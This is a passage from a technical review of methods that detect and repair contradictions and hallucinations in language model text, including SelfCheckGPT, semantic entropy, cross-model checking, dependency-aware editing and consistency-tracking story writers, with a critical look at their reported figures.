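| Writing model | Sentences with a conflict | Conflicts that online text couldn't settle | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Conflicts removed |
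|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 82.7% |

The judge's F1 scores were all near 80 percent. These models are long obsolete, so the figures are now of historical interest.

Stronger models had fewer conflicts, but the sampling settings may explain part of the difference. All four models wrote their descriptions with random sampling. For the second version, GPT-4 and ChatGPT always chose the most likely token, while Llama 2 and Vicuna sampled at random again. Suppose a model gives one birth year a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the second version always contains the more likely year, the two versions conflict 10 percent of the time. If the model samples the year at random both times, they conflict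 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, of the time.

For ChatGPT's descriptions, three passes of revision removed 75.8 percent of the conflicts, and dropping the remaining flagged sentences brought this to 89.5 percent. Dropping every flagged sentence at the start would have removed 94.8 percent, but also about a tenth of the informative sentences. Revision kept all of them. However, Mündler and colleagues counted a sentence as informative if it didn't lead to a conflict, whether or not it was true.

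The method also used many tokens. ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 259 tokens. Detecting conflicts used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, and mitigation used 90 times as many. Each prompt repeats all the text before the sentence being checked, so token use grows roughly with the square of the text's length. At 2023 prices, this cost only four or five US cents per description.

Mündler and colleagues also tried the method on 1,500 factual questions. The judge reported conflicts for 18.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 38.0 percent of Llama 2's. When the system also retrieved documents, these shares fell to 12.7 and 21.5 percent. Human reviewers confirmed 74 to 84 percent of the reported conflicts, so about 10.6 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 16.0 percent of Llama 2's had a real conflict even with retrieval. Many of these conflicts arose because the retrieved text was irrelevant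 or didn't contain the answer.

### Why the rates don't describe the delivered text

A text can conflict with a second sample in many places and still be consistent with itself. In its description of Thomas Chapais, a Canadian politician and historian, ChatGPT wrote that he was born on December 24, 1858, and died on August 17, 1946, at the age of 87. The dates and the age agree, but the method removed all three because the judge found conflicts with ChatGPT's second sample.

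The rate also depends heavily on how researchers ask for the second version. When the prompt contained the triple with a blank, ChatGPT's second version conflicted with the original for 17.7 percent of sentences. The rate was 10.3 percent when Mündler and colleagues had ChatGPT write and answer questions about each sentence, 5.1 percent when they asked it only to continue the text, since the new sentence was often about something else, and 0.2 percent when they asked it to rephrase the original. The wording of a later prompt would not affect a count of contradictions within the original text.

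Mündler and colleagues define self-contradiction as a model producing two inconsistent sentences from the same context, and they leave conflicts between different positions in a text to future work. Their method could still catch some of these conflicts. Suppose a model writes a history that gives the Calder Street library's opening year as 1931 in the first paragraph and 1934 in the third. When the model is prompted for a second version of the later sentence, the prompt includes the first paragraph, so the model may write 1931 and expose the conflict. If it writes 1934 again, the method leaves both dates in the text.

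### Does removing a conflict always remove a falsehood?

Mündler and colleagues argue that removing the conflicting information from a contradictory pair always makes the pair less false. This is true, because at least one of the statements must be false. But the reader receives only the original sentence, and if only the other one is false, the revision removes true information.

| Original sentence | Second version | Effect of deleting the detail |
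|---|---|---|
| Freeman was born in 1955. (False) | He was born in 1960. (False) | The text loses a falsehood. |
| The PlayStation 4 is the eighth generation of PlayStation. (False) | It is the fourth generation. (True) | The text loses a falsehood but doesn't gain the right answer. |
| The series *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4. (True) | It debuted on Netflix. (False) | The text loses a truth. |

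In the last example, Vicuna had correctly written that *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix, but the revised sentence mentions only the move. Mündler and colleagues say that such contradictory pairs reflect the model's uncertainty and that removing this uncertainty improves factuality. The model may well have been uncertain, but here the revision removed a true statement without removing any false ones.

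It is hard to tell how often this happens. Annotators labelled both sentences false in 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's conflicting pairs, which suggests that the original was true in at most 36.9 percent. But they labelled a sentence false whenever they couldn't find support for it online, and they couldn't settle 35.2 percent of ChatGPT's conflicts using online text. Those pairs presumably count among the 63.1 percent. If so, the annotators had evidence against both sentences in only about 28 percent of pairs, and the original detail may have been true in the unsettled ones.

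The judge's precision on ChatGPT's writing was 84.2 percent, so about one in six of the pairs it flagged did not conflict. Revising those pairs could delete further details for no reason.

In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) concludes that researchers should measure factual correctness and informativeness separately. Mündler and colleagues measured conflicts removed, sentences that provoke no conflict, and fluency. None of these measures counts the true and false statements in a revised text. If an editor has time, looking up a disputed detail is better than deleting it automatically.

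### SelfCheckGPT

One extra sample often misses an error because the model may happen to repeat itself. If a model gives the same wrong year 90 percent of the time, a single random sample will disagree with it only 10 percent of the time. With ten independent samples, the chance that at least one disagrees is

> 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65 percent.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples several more answers to the same question from a model and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. It flags the sentences that the new answers support least but doesn't rewrite them. As *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) describes it, the method assumes that a model's samples will agree if it has learned the answer and differ if it is hallucinating.

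The method has five versions, which compare the answers using the similarity of words in context, multiple-choice questions about the text, word frequencies, an NLI program, or a prompt to a judge model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) explains a version based on word sequences, which builds a simple statistical model from the samples and calculates how probable the original answer is under it. This takes little compute, but it compares wording rather than meaning, so a correct answer in unusual words can look suspicious.

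Mündler and colleagues reported that their judge beat SelfCheckGPT both at comparing pairs of sentences and at finding false sentences using 20 alternatives. But they tested only three of SelfCheckGPT's five versions, leaving out the two that use NLI or a judge model. Part of their judge's advantage may therefore come from using a language model to compare the sentences.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, another method based on many samples, measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, explain that it first groups answers that mean the same thing. "Marlow was born in 1898" and "Her birth year was 1898" go in the same group, usually because an NLI program finds that each entails the other. The method then calculates the entropy of the groups. If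 four of ten answers give 1898, four give 1901 and two give 1904, the result is

> −(0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.52 bits.

The value is zero if all ten give the same year. A high value is a reason to doubt the year the model gave, but it doesn't show which year is right.

A program first splits a long text into claims, writes a question for each one and samples several answers to every question. This can go wrong when a question has more than one correct answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", one answer may be "comedian" and another "writer", and both are correct.

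Bouchard and colleagues compared several such methods on biographies and on texts about science and geography, written by five models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct claim. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best method for each model and set of texts scored between 0.67 and 0.80. Methods that turned each claim into a question scored at most 0.65. A simpler method, which checks whether ten complete new answers support each claim, did about as well as any. Using more than five samples barely improved the results.

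They also tried deleting the claims with the least support. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, deleting half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 72 to about 90 percent, but it also removed many true claims. Out of every 100 claims, 72 were true at the start. About 45 of the 50 remaining claims were true, so the method deleted about 27 true claims and only about 23 false ones.

A small program that reads a model's internal values as the model writes can also find doubtful details, without extra samples. In the study by Obeso and colleagues, such a program scored 0.87 at spotting invented names, dates and citations in long texts by Llama 3.3 70B, or 0.90 when the researchers also adjusted the model. An adapted form of semantic entropy, which uses sampling, scored 0.71. The program needs access to the model's internal values, and somebody first has to train it on labelled examples.

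### Errors the model repeats

If a model wrongly gives 1898 in all ten samples, SelfCheckGPT will not flag the error and semantic entropy will be zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes confabulations as arbitrary mistakes and notes that SelfCheckGPT misses the errors a model makes consistently.

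Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores are largely a result of how the researchers selected the errors, because semantic entropy relies on disagreement between samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many that repeated, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

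Training a model to follow instructions may contribute to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after such training. Afterward, the models made at least ten times as many errors with an average token probability of 95 percent or more. When the researchers took ten more samples for each of these errors, 68.4 percent of the errors kept coming back. They report that semantic entropy's score fell from 0.78 before the training to 0.51 after it, which is close to guessing. The score of 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B, which has also had such training, suggests that the loss isn't always so severe.

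A much smaller test also found repeated errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and took three extra samples of each answer. Claude made eight errors and repeated two of them in every sample, while DeepSeek made nine and repeated four. Asking the models how confident they were worked better than counting agreement between samples, with scores of 0.94 against 0.79 for Claude and 0.96 against 0.77 for DeepSeek, though these scores are imprecise because there were so few errors. In longer texts, however, Bouchard and colleagues found that comparing claims with new samples worked better than asking for a confidence rating.

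Agreement between samples is a particularly poor guide on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a university course. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, 36 percent of such answers were wrong. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50 to 29 percent on 48 questions, which suggests that the agreement came partly from the model favouring certain positions in the list. Still, answers with more agreement were more often right in all twelve of the main comparisons, so agreement is some evidence, though weak, that an answer is right.

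Earlier mistakes in the same text can also make a later one look more certain. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for an unsupported claim that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. This is a problem for the method by Mündler and colleagues, which includes all the earlier text when prompting the model for a second version. If an early sentence wrongly gives Marlow's birthplace as Dublin, the model may name a Dublin school both times, and the judge will find no conflict.

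### Samples from other models

If different models make different mistakes, a second model could expose errors that the first repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. The researchers then trained a detector on the internal values of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Combining this with a detector for the first model improved detection of repeated errors for every model they tested.

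In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) present FINCH-ZK, a system that needs no access to a model's internal values. It rewords the user's request in several ways and collects answers from several models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. A contradiction scores 1, an accurate match 0 and an unclear case 0.5, and a weighted average of these scores determines which sentences are suspect. The method by Mündler and colleagues deletes details from suspect sentences, whereas FINCH-ZK corrects them and then revises the whole answer using the other models' answers. This can restore correct information missing from the original answer, but can also introduce new errors.

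FINCH-ZK was only slightly better than SelfCheckGPT at finding false sentences, with F1 scores of 49.2 and 46.8 percent. Goel and colleagues also had it revise answers to 198 hard science questions. The share of right answers rose from 71.7 to 75.8 percent (about eight questions) for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 68.2 to 76.8 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. A simple vote among several models raised Llama's share to 73.7 percent, so much of its gain may come from using other models' answers rather than from checking individual sentences.

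The study also reports a larger improvement for Llama, from 42.9 to 90.9 percent, in the share of complete responses that a judge model rated accurate. The 90.9 percent figure is doubtful because only 76.8 percent of the revised responses chose the right option. The judge apparently rated at least 14 percent of the responses accurate by mistake.

Other studies find that models share many of their errors. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 14 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong, and one wrong option is often designed to be tempting, so models may share fewer errors when they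 write freely. The 9.6 percent figure is also stricter, because it counts only cases where the second model made the same error consistently.

For 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

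## Repairing long texts and preventing new contradictions

Once a checker has quoted two conflicting passages, an editor has to decide how to repair them. Suppose the history of the Calder Street library gives its opening year as 1931 in one place and 1934 in another. Any of four repairs would remove the contradiction, but each needs different evidence.

| Repair | Repaired text | Evidence needed |
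|---|---|---|
| Keep one year | The library opened in 1934. | A source outside the text that supports 1934 |
| Delete both years | The council built the library to house the books. | None about the date, but the text must make sense without it |
| Attribute each year | The mayor dates the opening to 1931, and the parish history gives 1934. | Both sources, which the editor has found and read |
| State the uncertainty | The year of the opening is uncertain. | A search that failed to settle the question |

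The editor cannot attribute either year to a source if the model produced both from what it learned in training. Uncertainty also needs careful wording. "The library opened in 1931 or 1934" rules out every other year, although both dates could be wrong. "In the early 1930s" fits both dates but is still false if the library opened in 1929.

In fiction, the author can choose which of two contradictory details to keep. It usually takes the least work to keep the one that more of the story relies on. If a librarian's brown eyes matter to the plot in three chapters and one stray sentence makes them blue, the author should change that sentence.

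### Rechecking what depends on an edit

Correcting one statement can make others false. Suppose the history reads:

> The council opened the library in 1931 and appointed Edith Marlow, then 33, to run it. Marlow was born in 1898 and had taught at the village school. She ran the library for 30 years and retired in 1961, at 63. It was the first public library in the valley, and the next town opened one in 1933. The library has kept the same front door since it opened in 1934.

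The editor finds council minutes that record the opening in 1934, and changes 1931 to match. This removes one contradiction and creates three. Marlow's age and her years in charge are now wrong:

> age at appointment: 1934 − 1898 = 36
>
> years in charge: 1961 − 1934 = 27

(She would be 35 if her birthday came after the opening.) The library also can't have been the first in the valley if the next town opened one in 1933. Her retirement age of 63 depends only on 1898 and 1961, so it should stay.

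Recalculating the old figures is right only if someone calculated them from the old date. If the age of 33 came from Marlow's letter of appointment, the council may have hired her in 1931, three years before the building opened. Her age and her 30 years of service could then both be right, and the first sentence should distinguish her appointment from the opening.

An editor can recheck a text after any change of fact as follows:

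1. Write down the old value and the new one.
2. Search for the old value in every form, such as "1931", "that year" and "the early thirties".
3. List the statements that someone could have derived from it, including ages, durations, anniversaries and claims about what came first.
4. Find out where each of these came from, then recalculate or reword it if necessary.
5. Treat every changed statement as a new edit and start again, until nothing else changes.
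6. Compare the old and new texts to make sure that unrelated statements are intact.

The fifth step matters if, for example, another paragraph calls Marlow's 30 years the longest service in the county.

When a value in a text is edited, models often fail to update statements that depend on it but don't repeat it. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with 122 edits to invented research papers, each of which required changes to about 16 other sentences. In one edit, a collection shrinks from 215 documents to 80, so a sentence that describes it as "a few hundred items" has to change too. When the dependent sentences used loose descriptions like this, five models correctly updated between 15 and 70 percent of them. Asking the best model to write a short plan first lowered its score from 70.5 to 55.5 percent.

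Scores are much higher when all dependent sentences are counted, because most of them repeat the number. In a second test that included these easy cases, plain find-and-replace updated 75 percent of the sentences and the best model updated 90 percent. Some of the missed updates are debatable. Kruthof expects an editor to change "neither tiny nor sprawling" when the collection shrinks to 80 documents, but a reader could accept that description at either size.

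A system can also map the dependencies before anyone edits the text. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) links each passage to those it cites, those it needs to make sense, and those on related topics. When a user edits a passage, the system retrieves the linked passages and checks them after the edit. Across six models, the share of edits that left the document consistent rose from 57 to 76 percent. The comparison method gave the model the whole document but changed only the targeted section, which may explain part of the gap. The measure also covers structure and cross-references more than facts. LEDGER typically looks for unstated dependencies among only five to ten nearby passages, so it could miss that an age in chapter nine depends on a date in chapter one.

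### Writing from a record of the story

*ConWriter*, by Li and colleagues, tries to catch contradictions before they enter the text. It has a model write a story one scene at a time while keeping a record of what is true in it. A fixed part of the record holds the premise, the rules of the story's world, the characters' attributes, the style and the user's instructions. Another part changes as the story develops, and holds the events so far, the state of each character and object, their relationships, the timeline, and anything that later scenes must resolve.

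Before each scene, the system selects the relevant entries and sets three kinds of condition. Suppose Marlow gives the mayor the library's only key in the next scene. Marlow must have the key beforehand, the mayor must have it afterwards, and Marlow must not use it to lock up later that night. The system first confirms that the record supports the starting condition. The model then drafts the scene, and the system checks that the draft meets all the conditions. It also checks for wider errors of time, character, fact, common sense and style.

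If the draft fails, the model rewrites only the sentences at fault, with instructions about what to preserve, and the system checks the scene again. After a limited number of failed attempts, the system rejects the scene. Only accepted scenes update the record, so later scenes don't build on a known error. An error already in the record could still spread, since the system would check new scenes against it.

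Li and colleagues tested the method on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with three models. They compared it with direct writing and with DOME, a system that revises its outline as it writes and stores facts in a network of linked entries. The table shows average errors per 10,000 words.

| Minimum length | Direct writing | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
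| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

ConWriter had a lower error density than direct writing in eight of the nine combinations of model and length, and both had a density of zero in the ninth. This is fairly good evidence that ConWriter helps, but the size of each gain is uncertain. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, the density fell from 0.66 to 0.33, or from about 16 errors to 8 over 20 stories. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. ConWriter's stories were also often longer, which would make its error density look too low if the checker misses more errors in longer stories.

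In a test on five prompts, the method used about 3 times as many tokens per story as direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, 8 times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. It didn't work reliably with GPT-5 at the two longer lengths. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place or fixed them but missed the required length.

### Outlines, summaries and records

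Planning alone has a weaker record. In the original ConStory-Bench study, Li and colleagues tested two systems that write in several steps. SuperWriter, which has a model review and revise its own work, had an error density of 0.674, and DOME had 1.033, compared with 0.113 for GPT-5-Reasoning without a multi-step system. These figures don't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems may have used weaker underlying models.

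Comparisons that use the same model are more informative. In the ConWriter tests, DOME was better than direct writing at one length and worse at the other two. Wan and Chen compared more methods, including their own, NstAgent. The table gives the number of contradictions their judge reported per 10,000 words.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words |
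|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 9.3 | 8.0 | – | – |
| DOME | 16.8 | 11.4 | – | – |
| StoryWriter | 11.8 | 7.7 | – | – |
| Outline and running summary | 9.2 | 6.7 | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| NstAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Using an outline with a running summary made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's contradiction rate but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by about a sixth. An outline written in advance can't include details the model invents along the way, such as the colour of a character's coat. A running summary can, but the model rewrites it after every chapter and may drop or alter a detail each time.

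NstAgent uses the same outline and keeps separate entries for characters, past events and unresolved promises to the reader. The model updates individual entries without rewriting the rest. It can also search and reread earlier chapters and correct exact passages. With GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent did no better than a running summary at 10,000 words, but it produced 23 percent fewer contradictions at 100,000 words. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it produced 39 percent fewer at that length.

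The tools for rereading and correcting chapters also helped. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the record raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing these tools raised it to 9.8. A writing system should therefore keep the full text available, because even a good record omits some details.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent cost $1.32 for a story of 100,000 words, compared with $1.39 for the running summary. For a story of 10,000 words, it cost $0.17, compared with $0.02 for direct writing.

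### Training a model to avoid contradictions

A developer could instead train the model so that it needs less supervision. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues, who built PatternEval, used this method to train two small models that accept images, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

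Their baseline rewarded only correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their own method, PatternRL, also subtracts small penalties for the four faults that PatternEval measures. Leaked reasoning and repetition cost 0.05 each. Contradiction costs 0.02, as does performative reasoning, which is analysis that looks like support for the answer but adds none. The penalties can't exceed 0.1 in total, and the final reward can't fall below zero:

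> reward = the larger of 0 and (correctness − penalties)

A correct answer that contradicts itself and has no other fault therefore scores 0.98. The table shows the results on PatternEval with thinking turned off, as percentages of answers.

| Model and training | Contradiction | Leaked reasoning | Any of the four faults | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before | 12.96 | 25.80 | 44.22 | 45.71 |
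| 4B, correctness only | 13.83 | 33.83 | 51.55 | 48.05 |
| 4B, PatternRL | 11.01 | 24.51 | 38.47 | 47.30 |
| 8B, before | 9.65 | 23.44 | 36.77 | 49.37 |
| 8B, correctness only | 9.91 | 31.50 | 44.33 | 50.57 |
| 8B, PatternRL | 10.85 | 17.23 | 29.98 | 50.71 |

Training on correctness alone made both models more accurate but increased all four faults. In both models, PatternRL reduced the share of answers with any fault, but contradictions fell only in the smaller one.

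With 2,415 prompts, rates near 10 percent can easily differ by a percentage point by chance. The increases in contradiction after correctness-only training and the 8B model's increase under PatternRL could be noise. The 4B model's fall of about two points is less likely to be noise, but the results come from a single training run. The results offer little evidence that the penalty for contradiction worked.

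The small penalty is only part of the problem. The training method compares each answer with the others for the same prompt, so the penalty's effect depends on what else the model wrote. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are correct. If seven have no faults and one contradicts itself, the contradictory answer has the lowest score, and training discourages it. But suppose four leak reasoning, three have no faults and one contradicts itself. The average is then

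> (4 × 0.95 + 3 × 1 + 0.98) ÷ 8 = 0.9725

and the contradictory answer, at 0.98, is above average, so training makes it slightly more likely. If several answers are wrong and score zero, a correct answer that contradicts itself gets nearly as much encouragement as a consistent one.

Wrong answers score zero whether or not they contradict themselves, so the penalty has no effect on them. They made up about half of each model's answers on PatternEval. PatternRM, the program that detects the faults, checks only a random 60 percent of answers during training. Its precision on contradiction was 60 percent in a test against human labels, so many of its penalties probably fall on consistent answers.

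PatternEval's rule about leaked reasoning may understate PatternRL's benefit, because a model that leaks less may have more of its contradictions counted. PatternRL cut leakage by about six points in the 8B model, where contradictions rose, and by about one point in the 4B model, where they fell. This pattern fits the explanation, but two models are too few to confirm it.

### Checking when the model is uncertain

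A system could save effort by checking only the passages where a model's measured uncertainty is high. Li and colleagues proposed this in the ConStory-Bench study because entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was higher in passages with errors, but they didn't test it. The average probability of the chosen token, a second measure, differed even less than entropy. It was only 5 percent lower in passages with errors in one of the two models they examined and 8 percent lower in the other.

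ConWriter comes closest to a test. It scores each sentence of a draft for uncertainty, then combines the average, the highest score and any sudden jumps into a risk score for the scene. A high risk score gives the scene a larger budget for checking and repair, but doesn't trigger a repair by itself.

When Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of at least 3,000 words without this monitor, the error density rose from 0.13 to 0.55, or from about one error per 20 stories to about eight. The average length also doubled, from about 3,600 words to 7,600, so the lack of checking may not explain the whole increase.

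When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, ConWriter estimates uncertainty from the variety of words and the density of punctuation, although a sentence with many commas and unusual words may be consistent. The comparison doesn't separate this method from entropy, so it isn't a clean test of entropy either.

A better experiment would give every method the same number of checks. One version would check the sentences with the highest entropy, another would check random sentences, and a third would check sentences with names, numbers or dates. If the first did no better than the third, a writing system could simply consult its record whenever it states such a detail. That would also catch contradictions in low-entropy sentences, which an entropy trigger would miss.

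### Judging a repair

The judge of a repair should have had no part in making it, as with the re-ranked chatbot replies. The ConWriter tests largely meet this standard, since the judge, o4-mini, wrote none of the stories. The PatternRL tests don't, because Seed-2.0-Pro, which scored the final answers, was also one of three models that labelled the examples used to train PatternRM. The trained models may have learned partly to avoid what Seed-2.0-Pro flags, so a sample labelled by people would be better evidence.

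Counting contradictions isn't enough to judge a repair, since an empty text has none. Kruthof uses three measures: the share of direct edits made, the share of dependent sentences correctly updated, and the share of unrelated sentences damaged. In the Marlow passage, an editor that changes only 1931 makes the one direct edit but updates none of the three dependent claims. Another editor might update all three but also raise Marlow's retirement age from 63 to 66, which damages a correct statement. To test the measures, Kruthof scored dummy editors that returned the text unchanged, deleted all of it, or only added hedges. None earned undue credit for updating dependent sentences.

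An editor can find new conflicts by running the checker on the whole repaired text and comparing its flags with those from the original. Of the pairs flagged only after the repair, the editor should first check those that include an edited sentence. Judge models can give different verdicts on the same text, so it also helps to run the checker twice on the original. If those two runs disagree about five pairs, a few new flags after a repair may not mean that the repair introduced a contradiction.
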